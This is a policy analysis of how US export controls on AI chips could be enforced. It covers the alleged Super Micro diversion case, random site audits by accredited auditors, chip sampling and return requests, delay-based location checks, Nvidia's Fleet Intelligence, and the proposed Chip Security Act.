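BIS already requires inventory logs and six-monthly reports from Data Center Validated End Users (its pre-approved data centres), as Avellar and Grunewald describe. Together, these records are close to a baseline.

An inspector could use an accurate log to identify which chips to look for, and comparing two successive reports could reveal that some had gone. But a log doesn't record the site's normal readings, so BIS couldn't use it to interpret a new reading. And because the operator writes the log, a front company could report the same invented inventory twice a year unless someone checked it.

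With six months between reports, an operator could also move chips out the day after reporting and not have to account for them until the next report. Weekly readings would give the regulator about 25 chances in between to notice that they were missing. In the $120 million Malaysian case, the GPUs stayed in the data centre for only weeks, so they could have arrived and left between two reports.

The current status of the data centre programme is not entirely clear. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revoked some validated end-user authorisations in China, but these covered foreign-owned chip factories that had been receiving manufacturing equipment without individual licences. The BIS annual report lists regulatory changes from 20 January to 30 September 2025, and none withdraws the data centre programme. This suggests that the record-keeping duties remained in force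 at least until the end of that period.

Even if the programme is still running, many buyers have had no reason to join it. Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China* reports that, as of March 2026, exporters did not need a licence to ship Nvidia's AI chips to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. A buyer there could get the chips without BIS's advance approval, and so without having to keep logs.

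### The Super Micro indictment

The defendants in the largest American chip-smuggling case so far allegedly used this route. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to send servers built by Super Micro to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom the authorities called a "fixer".

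Prosecutors allege that, from 2024, the men arranged the sale of $2.5 billion of servers to a Southeast Asian firm, which court papers call Company-1, knowing that it would pass them on to China. Many servers allegedly went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, then to Company-1, then in unmarked boxes through brokers to Chinese buyers. About a fifth of the shipments by value came within a few weeks in 2025, just before a planned licence requirement for Southeast Asia.

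Super Micro's compliance auditors were supposed to confirm that Company-1 still had the servers. Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, reports allegations that two of the defendants helped set out non-working replicas in a warehouse Company-1 had rented, while the genuine servers were on their way to China. Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded people putting serial-number stickers on the replicas and their boxes. Sun allegedly photographed and filmed the display for one of the auditors, who was away from the site enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

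The inspection at the centre of the case was private, and the auditor allegedly didn't carry it out. Prosecutors also say the defendants tried to evade US government checks, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

Sun and Liaw pleaded not guilty in April 2026. Sun then pleaded guilty in October under an agreement with prosecutors, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. When Constantin (2026) reported Sun's guilty plea in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, Liaw still denied the charges and Chang had not appeared in court. The judge had set the trial for 2 November, according to ServerNews' *Соучредитель Supermicro с соучастником отрицают участие в контрабанде ИИ-чипов NVIDIA в Китай*, a Russian-language account of Bloomberg's reporting. In mid-November, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer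 as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still described the allegations as not established in court.

Sun's plea establishes his guilt on the charges he admitted, but it doesn't prove the case against Liaw or Chang, or every detail of what allegedly happened at the warehouse. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. The company says it has cooperated with them and that an independent review found its current senior managers did not know of the alleged scheme. Singapore is investigating the company separately and has complained of limited cooperation, which Super Micro disputes.

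### Checks that would have exposed the replicas

If the allegations are accurate, the replicas only had to look real in pictures. An inspector who chose a few servers at random and asked to see them running would have quickly discovered the fakes. If half the servers in the warehouse were dummies, a random sample of five would have about a 97 percent chance of including at least one, and if more than half were dummies, a smaller sample could give the same chance.

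A warehouse might not have enough power or cooling to run AI servers, and a buyer can have honest reasons for keeping new ones in boxes. The inspector could then take the sample to a data centre that can run them. If that isn't possible, the inspector should give a rating of "unverified", and a second visit should follow once the buyer has installed the servers.

Attestation would detect more convincing fakes, such as a cheap server that switches on and carries a copied serial number. The inspector would have to be at the machine, as when recording a baseline, to rule out a reply from a genuine chip elsewhere.

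None of this helps if the inspector isn't at the site. Part of the remedy is to make the result depend on more than one person. BIS or the chip's designer could choose the servers to test, send the attestation request from its own computer and receive the reply directly, so that an auditor could not pass a site based on photographs alone. BIS could also send a different inspector back to some sites at random. Any system of accredited private auditors would need similar protection, because the company under inspection may have a lot of money to spend on influencing the auditors.

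A deadline for recording baselines could have raised suspicion before anyone visited, because genuine servers on their way to China could not have attested from Company-1's site with reply times consistent with Southeast Asia. Even at the smuggling price of $400,000 each, $2.5 billion would buy about 6,250 servers, seven times the number at one of the illustrative sites. Company-1 might have explained a few dozen missing baselines as installation delays, but it probably could not have explained thousands that way.

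## Random site visits by accredited private auditors

BIS doesn't have enough officers to visit every data centre several times a year. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a March 2026 paper by Onni Aarne and Grunewald, points out that BIS had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. It proposes requiring importers of AI chips and some other controlled goods to hire private, BIS-accredited auditors to inspect their sites at random.

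### How the audits would work

Each auditor would submit an audit plan for BIS to approve. On a visit, the auditor would check that the data centre holds the expected number of servers and pick a few at random for closer inspection. The auditor would report any sign of diversion to BIS, which could penalise auditors that didn't carry out their plans. Big accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, manufacturers and new specialist firms could all apply for accreditation. Competition for customers would give them a reason to find cheaper methods.

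Aarne and Grunewald estimate that auditors would need to make about 70 visits a month for every million chips, at a total cost of about $2.5 million a year, which they treat as an upper bound. That is roughly $3,000 per visit and $2.50 a year per chip, a tiny fraction of the chip's value of about $50,000. The 840 visits a year would be nearly half the number of end-use checks BIS completed in fiscal 2025.

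They also estimate, with high uncertainty, that three BIS staff could set up the programme in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could run it. This may not save BIS any staff at first. Export control officers averaged about 135 checks each in fiscal 2025, so about six of them could make 840 visits if a data centre visit took no longer than an average check. Any staff saving should grow with the market, because more data centres need more visits but BIS would not necessarily have more accredited firms to supervise.

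BIS could make audits a condition of export licences, or exempt exporters from licensing if the buyer uses an approved auditor. Until recently, neither option would have affected a buyer in Malaysia, because exporters didn't need a licence to ship there. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for certain US-related parties. It also covers the United Arab Emirates, except for deals that involve only preapproved companies.

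The same rule removed the Data Center Validated End User authorisation and presumably its requirements for inventory logs and six-monthly reports. Aarne and Grunewald had cited the wider validated end-user programme as evidence that BIS already knows how to vet companies, analyse their reports and coordinate site visits. BIS still has that experience, but an audit programme would now need its own record-keeping requirement.

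A condition on new licences would generally not cover chips already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a partial exception, in which chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if the centre starts providing large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS could require audits in return for granting it. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

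Private checks have a modest precedent in export licensing. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that, since January 2026, exporters seeking a more lenient review to send chips such as the H200 to China have first had to get a third party to test the chips' performance. But this testing takes place in the United States, where it is much easier to supervise than a visit to a data centre in Malaysia.

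### Where 70 visits a month could come from

According to Aarne and Grunewald, 70 visits a month per million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if auditors inspect sites with more chips more often. Simple arithmetic gives the same answer for the illustrative fleet. In six months, auditors would make 420 visits to 140 sites, an average of three each. If the visits happen at random times, independently of one another, the chance that a particular site gets none is e^(−3), or about 5 percent. The chance of at least one visit is therefore

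1 − e^(−3) ≈ 95%

This agreement doesn't confirm their estimate, because it depends on assuming 140 sites. If the same million chips were spread over 280 sites, 420 visits would average 1.5 per site and the chance would fall to 78 percent. The number of visits needed depends on the number of sites, however many chips they hold. Twenty sites with 50,000 chips each would need ten visits a month for the same 95 percent chance, while a thousand sites with 1,000 chips each would need 500 a month.

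Visiting larger sites more often reduces the total number of visits needed. Suppose 20 large sites hold 80 percent of the chips and 120 small ones hold the rest. With the most efficient allocation, about 280 visits in six months, instead of 420, would give a random chip a 95 percent chance of having its site visited. But the chance of a visit would be 99 percent at a large site and only 79 percent at a small one, so a smuggler who understood the schedule would use a small site. BIS should probably set a minimum frequency for every site before adding visits to the larger ones.

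Completely random timing also wastes visits, since some sites would get six while others got none. If BIS drew 70 of the 140 sites each month with no repeats within the month, each site would have a 98 percent chance of at least one visit in six months. With this method, 55 visits a month would be enough for a 95 percent chance.

An operator could prepare for visits made on a fixed schedule. It could borrow servers for the day, or receive a shipment just after one visit and send it on before the next. In the $120 million Malaysian case, the GPUs stayed for only weeks. If operators did not exploit the schedule, fixed visits would work even better than random ones, because an auditor who came every two months would always arrive within two months of a diversion.

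| Schedule, with three visits per site in six months on average | Average wait for a visit after a diversion | Longest possible wait | Can the operator predict visits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every two months on a fixed date | 1 month | 2 months | Yes |
| Completely random dates | 2 months | No limit | No |
| One random date in each two-month period | 1.2 months | Almost 4 months | Partly |

Choosing one random date in each two-month period looks like the best compromise. But an operator visited in the first week could expect no more visits in that period. BIS could address this by reserving some visits for sites that auditors have just inspected.

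### How many chips to examine on each visit

Getting to the site is only part of detecting a diversion. A count of servers would reveal empty racks, but if the operator has filled the gaps with dummies, the auditor has to examine some of them closely. Suppose a site should hold N chips, D of them are missing or fake, and the auditor examines n at random. Each bad chip has a 1 − n/N chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance of missing all D is approximately (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β, the risk of missing them all that the regulator will accept, and solving for n gives

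n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/D))

At an illustrative site with 7,100 chips and β = 5 percent (a 95 percent chance of detection), an auditor would need to sample about 290 chips to find a 1 percent loss (71 chips) and about 2,470 to find a 0.1 percent loss (seven chips). To find a single fake, the auditor would need to examine 6,745 chips, or 95 percent of the chips at the site.

The 95 percent estimate for six months of visits therefore assumes that every visit to a site with missing chips reveals the loss. If a visit examines only a few chips, the chance of detection can be far lower. The table combines both steps for the illustrative fleet, assuming an average of three randomly timed visits per site and a dummy in place of every missing chip.

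| Chips examined per visit | 7 chips replaced (0.1%) | 71 replaced (1%) | 710 replaced (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8% | 54% | 94% |
| 290 | 53% | 94% | 95% |
| 2,470 | 94% | 95% | 95% |

If only one chip were fake and auditors examined 30 per visit, the chance of finding it within six months would be about 1 percent. A small sample is enough to catch an operator who has replaced a tenth of the site, so the sample size should depend on how much loss the regulator will tolerate. In the illustrative fleet, a 1 percent loss at every site would total 10,000 chips.

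The chance of detection also depends on how the auditor spreads the sample across servers. Smugglers are likely to take whole servers, so a 1 percent loss would be about nine of the site's nearly 900 servers. An auditor who checked all eight chips in each of 36 servers would examine 288 chips but have only about a 31 percent chance of finding a dummy. Checking one chip in each of about 250 servers would raise the chance to 95 percent.

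Opening 250 servers in a working data centre would take one person more than 40 hours at ten minutes each, which is hard to fit into a $3,000 visit that also includes travel. Attestation could check most of the sample much faster, and the auditor could restart a few servers as on the day of installation.

### Sending chips to the inspector

Random return requests, the alternative to video, replace the site visit. Owners get 24 to 48 hours to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US office, where staff check each chip's identity, look for tampering and send it back. If a chip doesn't arrive, the regulator investigates or sends someone to the site.

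CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) calculates how many requests this would take. If m chips are missing from a total of S, the number needed to find at least one with probability p is

ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − m/S)

Inspectors would need to request 229 randomly chosen chips to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the loss of 10,000 chips from a million. Repeating this every six months would take about 460 requests a year, or roughly one for every 2,000 chips. Having the owners send the chips saves a lot of travel, because inspectors would otherwise have to visit about 113 of the 140 sites in the illustrative fleet to see all 229.

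The burden on owners should be small. A site with 7,100 chips would get three or four requests a year, while it would replace about 32 chips anyway because of faults. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could also lend owners chips from a reserve stock while theirs are away.

Most of the cost would fall on the government. CNAS estimates that each request would cost about $200, on top of fixed costs of about $10.8 million a year, mainly for three central staff and one in each of 30 offices. Including the fixed costs, each request would cost nearly $22,000 at 500 requests a year, or about $2,400 at 5,000. A pilot that used part of BIS's existing inspection capacity could cost less than $1 million. Avellar and Grunewald would start with a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. With one officer in each country and the same central team, staff would cost about $1.8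 million a year on CNAS's figures. The offices would also need secure storage and people trained to recognise a replica or a swapped serial number.

Even with the short deadline, a smuggler could fly a chip from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in a suitcase. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established courier such as FedEx or DHL, whose records would show where the parcel started. The smuggler could still carry the chip to Malaysia and post it from there. It would probably be harder to persuade the Chinese buyer to shut down a server and give back one of its chips within a day. Asking for several chips at once would make this harder still.

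Requests at the rate CNAS proposes are much more likely to detect large losses across the whole fleet than smaller ones at a single site. An operator that had diverted 710 of its 7,100 chips would have about a 28 percent chance of being asked for at least one of them in a year. For the 2,400 chips in the $120 million order, the chance would be about 42 percent in six months.

CNAS also suggests exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer, as long as these purchases remain a small part of the market. The exemption would be risky now that the best smuggling estimates attribute so many chips to small vendors, who could split their orders among shell companies.

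### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor has a reason to pick a lenient one, and the auditor has a reason to keep the company happy. Aarne and Grunewald rely on BIS to prevent this through accreditation, approved plans and penalties. But BIS can penalise only the failures it discovers, and the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that BIS did not effectively monitor even its own verifications in China and Hong Kong. In the Super Micro case, a private auditor allegedly accepted photographs and video of replicas.

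Pollution control offers good experimental evidence on this problem. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other teams repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors in this group were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

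Because the researchers made these changes together, it is hard to tell which mattered most. A smuggler with $120 million of chips could also offer a much larger bribe than a typical factory could, and a front company may only need to deceive auditors for a few months. Still, the experiment is a strong reason not to let importers choose their auditors.

BIS could collect the fees from importers, pay the auditors itself and assign a firm at random to each visit. Firms could still compete on price when they apply to join the pool. Suppose BIS had three accredited firms and a smuggler bribed one of them. If that firm made every visit to the smuggler's site, the chance of detection would be zero. With random assignment, honest firms would make an average of two of the three visits in six months, and the chance of at least one visit by an honest firm would be about 86 percent.

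BIS would also need to repeat some inspections without telling the original auditor. Rechecking 5 percent of 840 visits would mean 42 extra visits a year. A firm that faked 20 inspections would have about a 64 percent chance of having at least one rechecked, compared with about 14 percent for a firm that faked three. The penalty would therefore have to be severe, such as permanent loss of accreditation, to deter an auditor from taking a customer's bribe to fake a few visits.

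### Permission to enter, and what inspectors can see

The United States can't order a foreign company to admit auditors, but it can refuse to license exports to companies that won't agree to audits. A private auditor entering with the operator's permission may cause less diplomatic trouble than an American official, though the host government could still object. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes a US rule that allows tighter restrictions on companies when their governments prevent end-use checks. BIS might need to state that blocking an accredited auditor has the same consequences.

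CNAS suggests another approach, in which countries such as Malaysia and Singapore run their own verification programmes with training from BIS. This would ease concerns about sovereignty, but the results would depend on how motivated each government was to find unauthorised chip movements.

China would probably be the hardest country to audit, if approved chips ever ship there. Beijing has told Chinese businesses to ignore certain American sanctions, and a commentator quoted by Kharon, a compliance-data vendor, expects this to make cooperation with US checks harder. He thinks some companies will still cooperate to keep their American and European suppliers.

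Data centre operators may also worry that auditors will see customers' data or learn how competitors build their systems. Baker notes that states had similar concerns in nuclear arms control, yet the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to disclose even the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. He expects some people to remain uneasy about having inspectors near sensitive equipment, even if the inspection methods protect privacy. He finds that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all followed weaker ones, which supports starting with a small audit programme and expanding it as operators get used to the visits.

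An auditor can check a chip's location without seeing the data it is processing. Counting servers, reading serial numbers and receiving attestations would be enough for most visits, and the operator could escort the auditor throughout. The records may be more sensitive than the visit. Avellar and Grunewald would have auditors upload photographs and inventory records to a central BIS database. A thief or a foreign intelligence agency could use these, together with the rack maps that companies submit before a visit, to find some of the most valuable computers in the world, so BIS would have to protect the records and maps accordingly.

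## Measuring a chip's location by signal delay

Between site inspections, a regulator can check a chip's location by timing its replies over the internet. This method, called delay-based location verification, needs nobody at the site and probably no new hardware in the chip. Brass and Aarne described it in a 2024 report for IAPS, and Avellar and Grunewald build on their work.

### How one reading works

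A landmark server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back. The landmark checks the signature and records how long the exchange took. Nobody can prepare the signature in advance because the number is new each time, and a computer closer to the landmark can't answer in the chip's place because only the chip holds the key.

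Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The round trip covers the distance twice, so if a chip replies in t milliseconds, its greatest possible distance in kilometres is

D = 200 × t/2 = 100t

A reply in 6 ms puts the chip within 600 km of the landmark. The chip is usually much closer than that, since cables rarely run straight and both the network equipment and the chip take time to respond. If the chip takes 2 ms to sign the challenge, that alone adds 200 km to the limit. These delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is.

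The landmark can repeat the exchange many times and keep the fastest reply. Every reply gives a valid upper limit on the chip's distance, and the fastest gives the tightest limit, so a brief period of heavy traffic doesn't spoil the measurement. Only the landmark needs an accurate clock, which is useful because the chip's owner might tamper with the chip's clock.

GPS would be far more precise than signal delay, to within about 3 metres in good conditions, but its signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre and are easy to fake. IAPS notes that researchers once used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything.

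### Combining two or three landmarks

Suppose a chip is meant to be in a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and the regulator has landmarks in Singapore, Penang (an island in north-western Malaysia) and Bangkok. The distances below are real, but the delays are invented.

The Singapore landmark, about 300 km from the data centre, gets a reply in 6 ms, so the chip is within 600 km of Singapore. Hainan, the nearest large Chinese territory, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so this one reply rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. The chip could still be in Singapore or on the Indonesian island of Sumatra.

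The Penang landmark gets a reply in 5 ms, which puts the chip within 500 km of Penang. Singapore is about 600 km from Penang, so the chip can't be in Singapore. It must be where the two circles overlap. The overlap is about 500 km wide and 900 km long, and covers less than a third of the area of the Singapore circle.

Bangkok's reply takes 20 ms, which puts the chip within 2,000 km of Bangkok. This doesn't narrow the location any further, because everywhere in the overlap is already within about 1,430 km of Bangkok. A single landmark in Kuala Lumpur with a reply time of 0.5 ms would narrow the location more than all three together, since the chip would have to be within 50 km of that landmark.

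Even 50 km is too coarse to identify a building. Some algorithms estimate the most likely position inside the overlap. According to IAPS, recent ones have a median error below 10 km when there are many well-placed landmarks, while errors for delay-based methods in general range from about 10 to 1,000 km. Researchers developed most of these methods to check where cloud companies store data, so they assumed the cheater would be a company that might cut corners to save money, not a smuggler with millions of dollars at stake.

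### Two tests from the same replies

The regulator can use the distance limit to test whether the chip could be in a forbidden country, and can compare the delays with the site's baseline to test whether the chip has moved. The table shows both tests for the Kuala Lumpur site, using only the Singapore landmark and a baseline of 6 ms.

| What has happened | Round trip | Distance limit | Does the limit rule out China? | Do the delays match the baseline? |
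|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 ms | 600 km | Yes | Yes |
| The chips move 20 km across Kuala Lumpur | 6.2 ms | 620 km | Yes | Probably |
| The chips move to Singapore | 1 ms | 100 km | Yes | No |
| The internet provider changes its route, and the chips stay put | 9 ms | 900 km | Yes | No |
| A network fault sends traffic on a long detour, and the chips stay put | 25 ms | 2,500 km | No | No |
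| The chips move to Shenzhen | 35 ms | 3,500 km | No | No |

A short move passes the distance test because the limit is much larger than the move. That is the right result if the regulator only wants to keep chips out of China. But if it has authorised one building in Shanghai and not the next, the test cannot detect a move between them.

The baseline comparison can miss a short move too. A move of 20 km adds at most about 0.2 ms to the delay if the signal follows the same route, and ordinary variation could easily hide that. The new building might have a different internet provider, which would change the delay by more, but the regulator can't rely on that. A gap in the replies is a better clue, since nobody can move a server without unplugging it.

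The baseline comparison also fails when only the route changes. In the table, the provider's new route adds 3 ms, so the comparison flags the site even though its chips are where they should be and still clearly outside China.

Failing the distance test means only that the regulator can't rule out that the chip is in China. In an extreme example from IAPS, the round trip between Seoul and Shanghai averages about 356 ms, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul. A reply in 356 ms would place the chip within 35,600 km, which rules out nowhere on Earth because no two places are much more than 20,000 km apart. Passing the test is much stronger evidence of a chip's location than failing it, provided the key is secret and the landmark can be trusted.

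### How tight the limit can be

IAPS tried the distance test on real network timings between Osaka and two other cities. A signal from a Tokyo data centre took 4.665 ms one way to reach Osaka, so the data centre could be at most 933 km away, which makes a location in China implausible. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 ms, which gives a limit of 4,848 km, so a regulator would rightly refuse to clear the chip. Both limits are far larger than the true distances, about 400 km for Tokyo and 1,400 km for Shanghai.

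These limits assume that the signal travels through ordinary fibre. Radio and laser links can carry signals faster, at close to the speed of light in a vacuum (300 km per millisecond). If the regulator used that speed to be safe, the Tokyo chip's limit would grow to about 1,400 km. The circle would then just reach Shanghai, and a chip that really was in Tokyo would fail. Based on some experiments with real timings, IAPS thinks permitted chips might fail this stricter test more than half the time. It suggests using the fibre speed at first and switching to the stricter test if faster links become a serious problem.

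A closer landmark helps with either speed. How close it needs to be depends on the border. A landmark in Seoul would need a reply within 6 ms to rule out Qingdao, which is about 600 km away, and a faster one to rule out nearer parts of the Chinese coast. A landmark in Gdansk, Poland, would need a reply within 1 ms to rule out Kaliningrad, Russia, which is only about 100 km away.

For that reason, IAPS would put a landmark in each major city or subregion of East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, but only several in each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. It expects several dozen landmarks worldwide to be enough for the distance test. Checking chips' locations at the level of a single data centre would take many more.

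### What the method misses

As Avellar and Grunewald point out, the method can't check chips in transit or storage. It also can't check chips that are switched off, or locate a smuggled chip in China if its new owner stops it from communicating with the landmarks. Some lawful data centres have no connection to outside networks for security reasons, so the regulator would have to inspect them in person.

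This method works only if the chip's key stays secret. If someone copies the key, a computer in a permitted place can respond in place of a chip thousands of kilometres away, and the timing will look correct. The method also requires landmarks that haven't been tampered with. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift a computer's estimated position by about 700 km. Landmarks close to China would give tighter limits on a chip's location, but the Chinese government might also find them easier to tamper with.

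An operator can also interfere with the delays. Slowing the replies can't help a chip pass the distance test, but it can make an estimate of the chip's position less precise. Faster private links are more worrying because they could make a chip look closer to a landmark than it is. IAPS expects the method to deter companies anxious to avoid getting caught, and probably also shell companies that will spend money on evasion but want to stay hidden. It would not reliably stop a government that doesn't mind being discovered, though it would make running an illicit data centre more expensive. A chip registry makes deception harder because each chip must then appear to be at a specific address, not just somewhere outside China.

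### What already exists

According to Avellar and Grunewald, a rudimentary version of the method has already worked on Nvidia's H100, but they don't give the prototype's error, the number of chips or the distances involved. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* also cites H100 demonstrations as evidence that the method is feasible. The prototype is good evidence that an H100 can answer a signed, timed challenge, but little evidence of how often thousands of them in a working data centre would raise false alarms.

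Google may have more experience. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, citing a Reuters report from May 2025, says that Google's parent company uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft. Google's task is easier because it owns the chips, the buildings and much of the network, and has no reason to falsify the readings.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to a working system for other companies' data centres. The customer installs a program on its servers, which TecnoAndroid describes as open-source software that reads data about the GPUs, without changing anything, and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. The data cover the hardware's condition, its integrity and the customer's inventory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says Nvidia has developed a way to estimate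 a GPU's location by combining such data with network delays. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Nvidia told Reuters that the software could show which country a chip is in, but didn't say whether it would work against smuggling.

The software works with three generations of chips, but TecnoAndroid reports cryptographic attestation only for the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The oldest, Hopper, includes the H100s in the $120 million Malaysian order and the H200s that the Commerce Department approved for Chinese buyers. Without attestation, a regulator would rely on a program that runs on the owner's computers.

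Fleet Intelligence began as an optional tool and mostly remains one, apart from the planned requirement for foreign neoclouds. Tom's Hardware reports that cloud companies in Southeast Asia already have to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, but that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that runs the software. In a baseline-and-audit scheme, Nvidia would have to receive this data automatically from all of them, because the regulator can learn very little from a missing reading if customers can choose not to report.

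CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes the tool as a way to verify chips for Commerce Department audits. This suggests that customers would produce the evidence when BIS asks for it, not every week. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers that don't comply. TecnoAndroid notes that the number of GPUs the software covers does not measure how well it detects diversion.

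### Two cost estimates that don't match

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a delay-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the firmware (the chip's built-in control software) plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. They cite the IAPS report for both figures, but the annual figure doesn't appear in it.

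The IAPS report estimates that each landmark would cost about $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, though it calls these figures extremely tentative. Three dozen landmarks would therefore cost between $270,000 and $810,000 over three years, which fits the total of less than $1 million.

The later estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year is hard to reconcile with the earlier figures. Even at $6,500 each, $2.5 million would pay for about 385 landmarks and $12.5 million for about 1,900. If the network still had three dozen landmarks, each would cost roughly $70,000 to $350,000 a year.

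Staffing costs might explain part of the gap. The IAPS costs for each landmark cover the server, data centre fees and maintenance, but a network that smugglers want to deceive also needs people to secure it and investigate strange results. Ten people at $250,000 each would account for the lower figure. A network dense enough to check individual cities could also cost more. Avellar and Grunewald don't say which of these they had in mind, and they may have treated the IAPS total for the whole system as the cost of the firmware alone.

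The lower estimate seems plausible for the servers themselves, but too low for a service that a regulator could rely on. The higher one might be right, but nobody can check it without knowing how many landmarks and staff it is based on. The difference between the estimates matters less than it seems to for the illustrative fleet, because even $12.5 million a year is only $12.50 per chip.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

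The Chip Security Act could turn location checks from a company policy into a legal duty. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga (2026) proposed adding the most detailed recent version to the annual defence bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. This version would give the Commerce Secretary one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered AI chip sent abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the Secretary names.

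Inspections could satisfy this requirement. The text accepts four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic declarations by an American company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- timed replies to a trusted landmark server;
- anything else that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that a chip has not been diverted.

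The declarations, which the text calls attestations, are statements by a company, not cryptographic proofs. An American company making one would also have to certify that it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

An exporter couldn't assume inspections would be enough everywhere, because the Secretary could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. The text also doesn't set a minimum number of visits or of chips to examine. An annual visit that checked 30 chips might count as a periodic audit, though it would miss most small thefts.

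The act is about diversion to particular countries, so the distance test alone could meet its main requirement. Moving chips to an unauthorised building elsewhere in Malaysia would not be diversion to a destination of concern. However, the act would also let the Secretary verify chips' locations and owners, record both, and require companies to supply the information. That would give BIS clear authority to build a chip registry, which would provide much of a baseline.

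The original bill would have required companies to tell the Commerce Department when a chip moved or turned up outside its licensed location, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*. Under the June text, the final rule "may" require a report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, but companies would first have reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* summarises the act as requiring chipmakers to track their chips and report suspected diversion, which is stricter than the June wording. The Secretary could waive the requirements to protect American competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

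The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million between 2026 and 2031. They would write the regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports to Congress. The list doesn't include following up failed readings or visiting sites, so an active inspection programme would probably need more people.

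The office also expects the act's private-sector mandate to cost less than $214 million a year. This figure is a limited guide to the cost of tracking because the office doesn't treat conditions on export licences as mandates. It covers only the information that companies without a licence would have to provide.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act unanimously in March 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by 11 November the Senate's version of the defence bill included the act, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it. The version of the act cleared for the final bill in early December had minimal changes, according to Eastland. The defence bill had yet to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

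### The dispute over the act

The chip industry's main objection was that the technology might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, unproven and potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it. Infobae reports his claim, citing an interview with MIT Technology Review. Foster admits that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't confirm it.

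Nvidia's announcement on 30 November makes it harder for the company to argue that location software is impossible, since it is about to require neoclouds to use it. Nvidia can still argue that nobody has shown how well the software works against a determined smuggler, and the limited published evidence on the H100 prototype supports that point. If the software proved unreliable, the act would still allow inspections.

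Nvidia has also said that its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a computer, and a kill switch would let someone disable the chip remotely. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the act, replies that the text explicitly forbids all three. This slightly overstates the June text, which says that nothing in the act directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, a change to the hardware or anything that seriously weakens the chip's security, but doesn't ban them.

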